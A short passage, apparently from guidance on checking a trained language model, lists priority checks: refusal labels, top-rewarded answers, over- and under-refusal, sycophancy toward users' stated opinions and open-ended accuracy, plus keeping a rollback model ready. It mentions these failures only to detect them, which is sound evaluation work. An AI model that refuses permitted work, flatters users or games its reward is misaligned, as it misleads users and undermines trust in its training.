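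If a team can run only a few of these checks, it should start by checking the refusal labels, the highest-rewarded answers, whether the model refuses too much or too little, sycophancy when users state an opinion, and accuracy on open-ended questions. These checks cover several of the most harmful failures and need neither a second training run nor a large group of raters. The team should also keep the old model ready to run and practise switching back to it, because users keep talking to the faulty model until the switch is complete.
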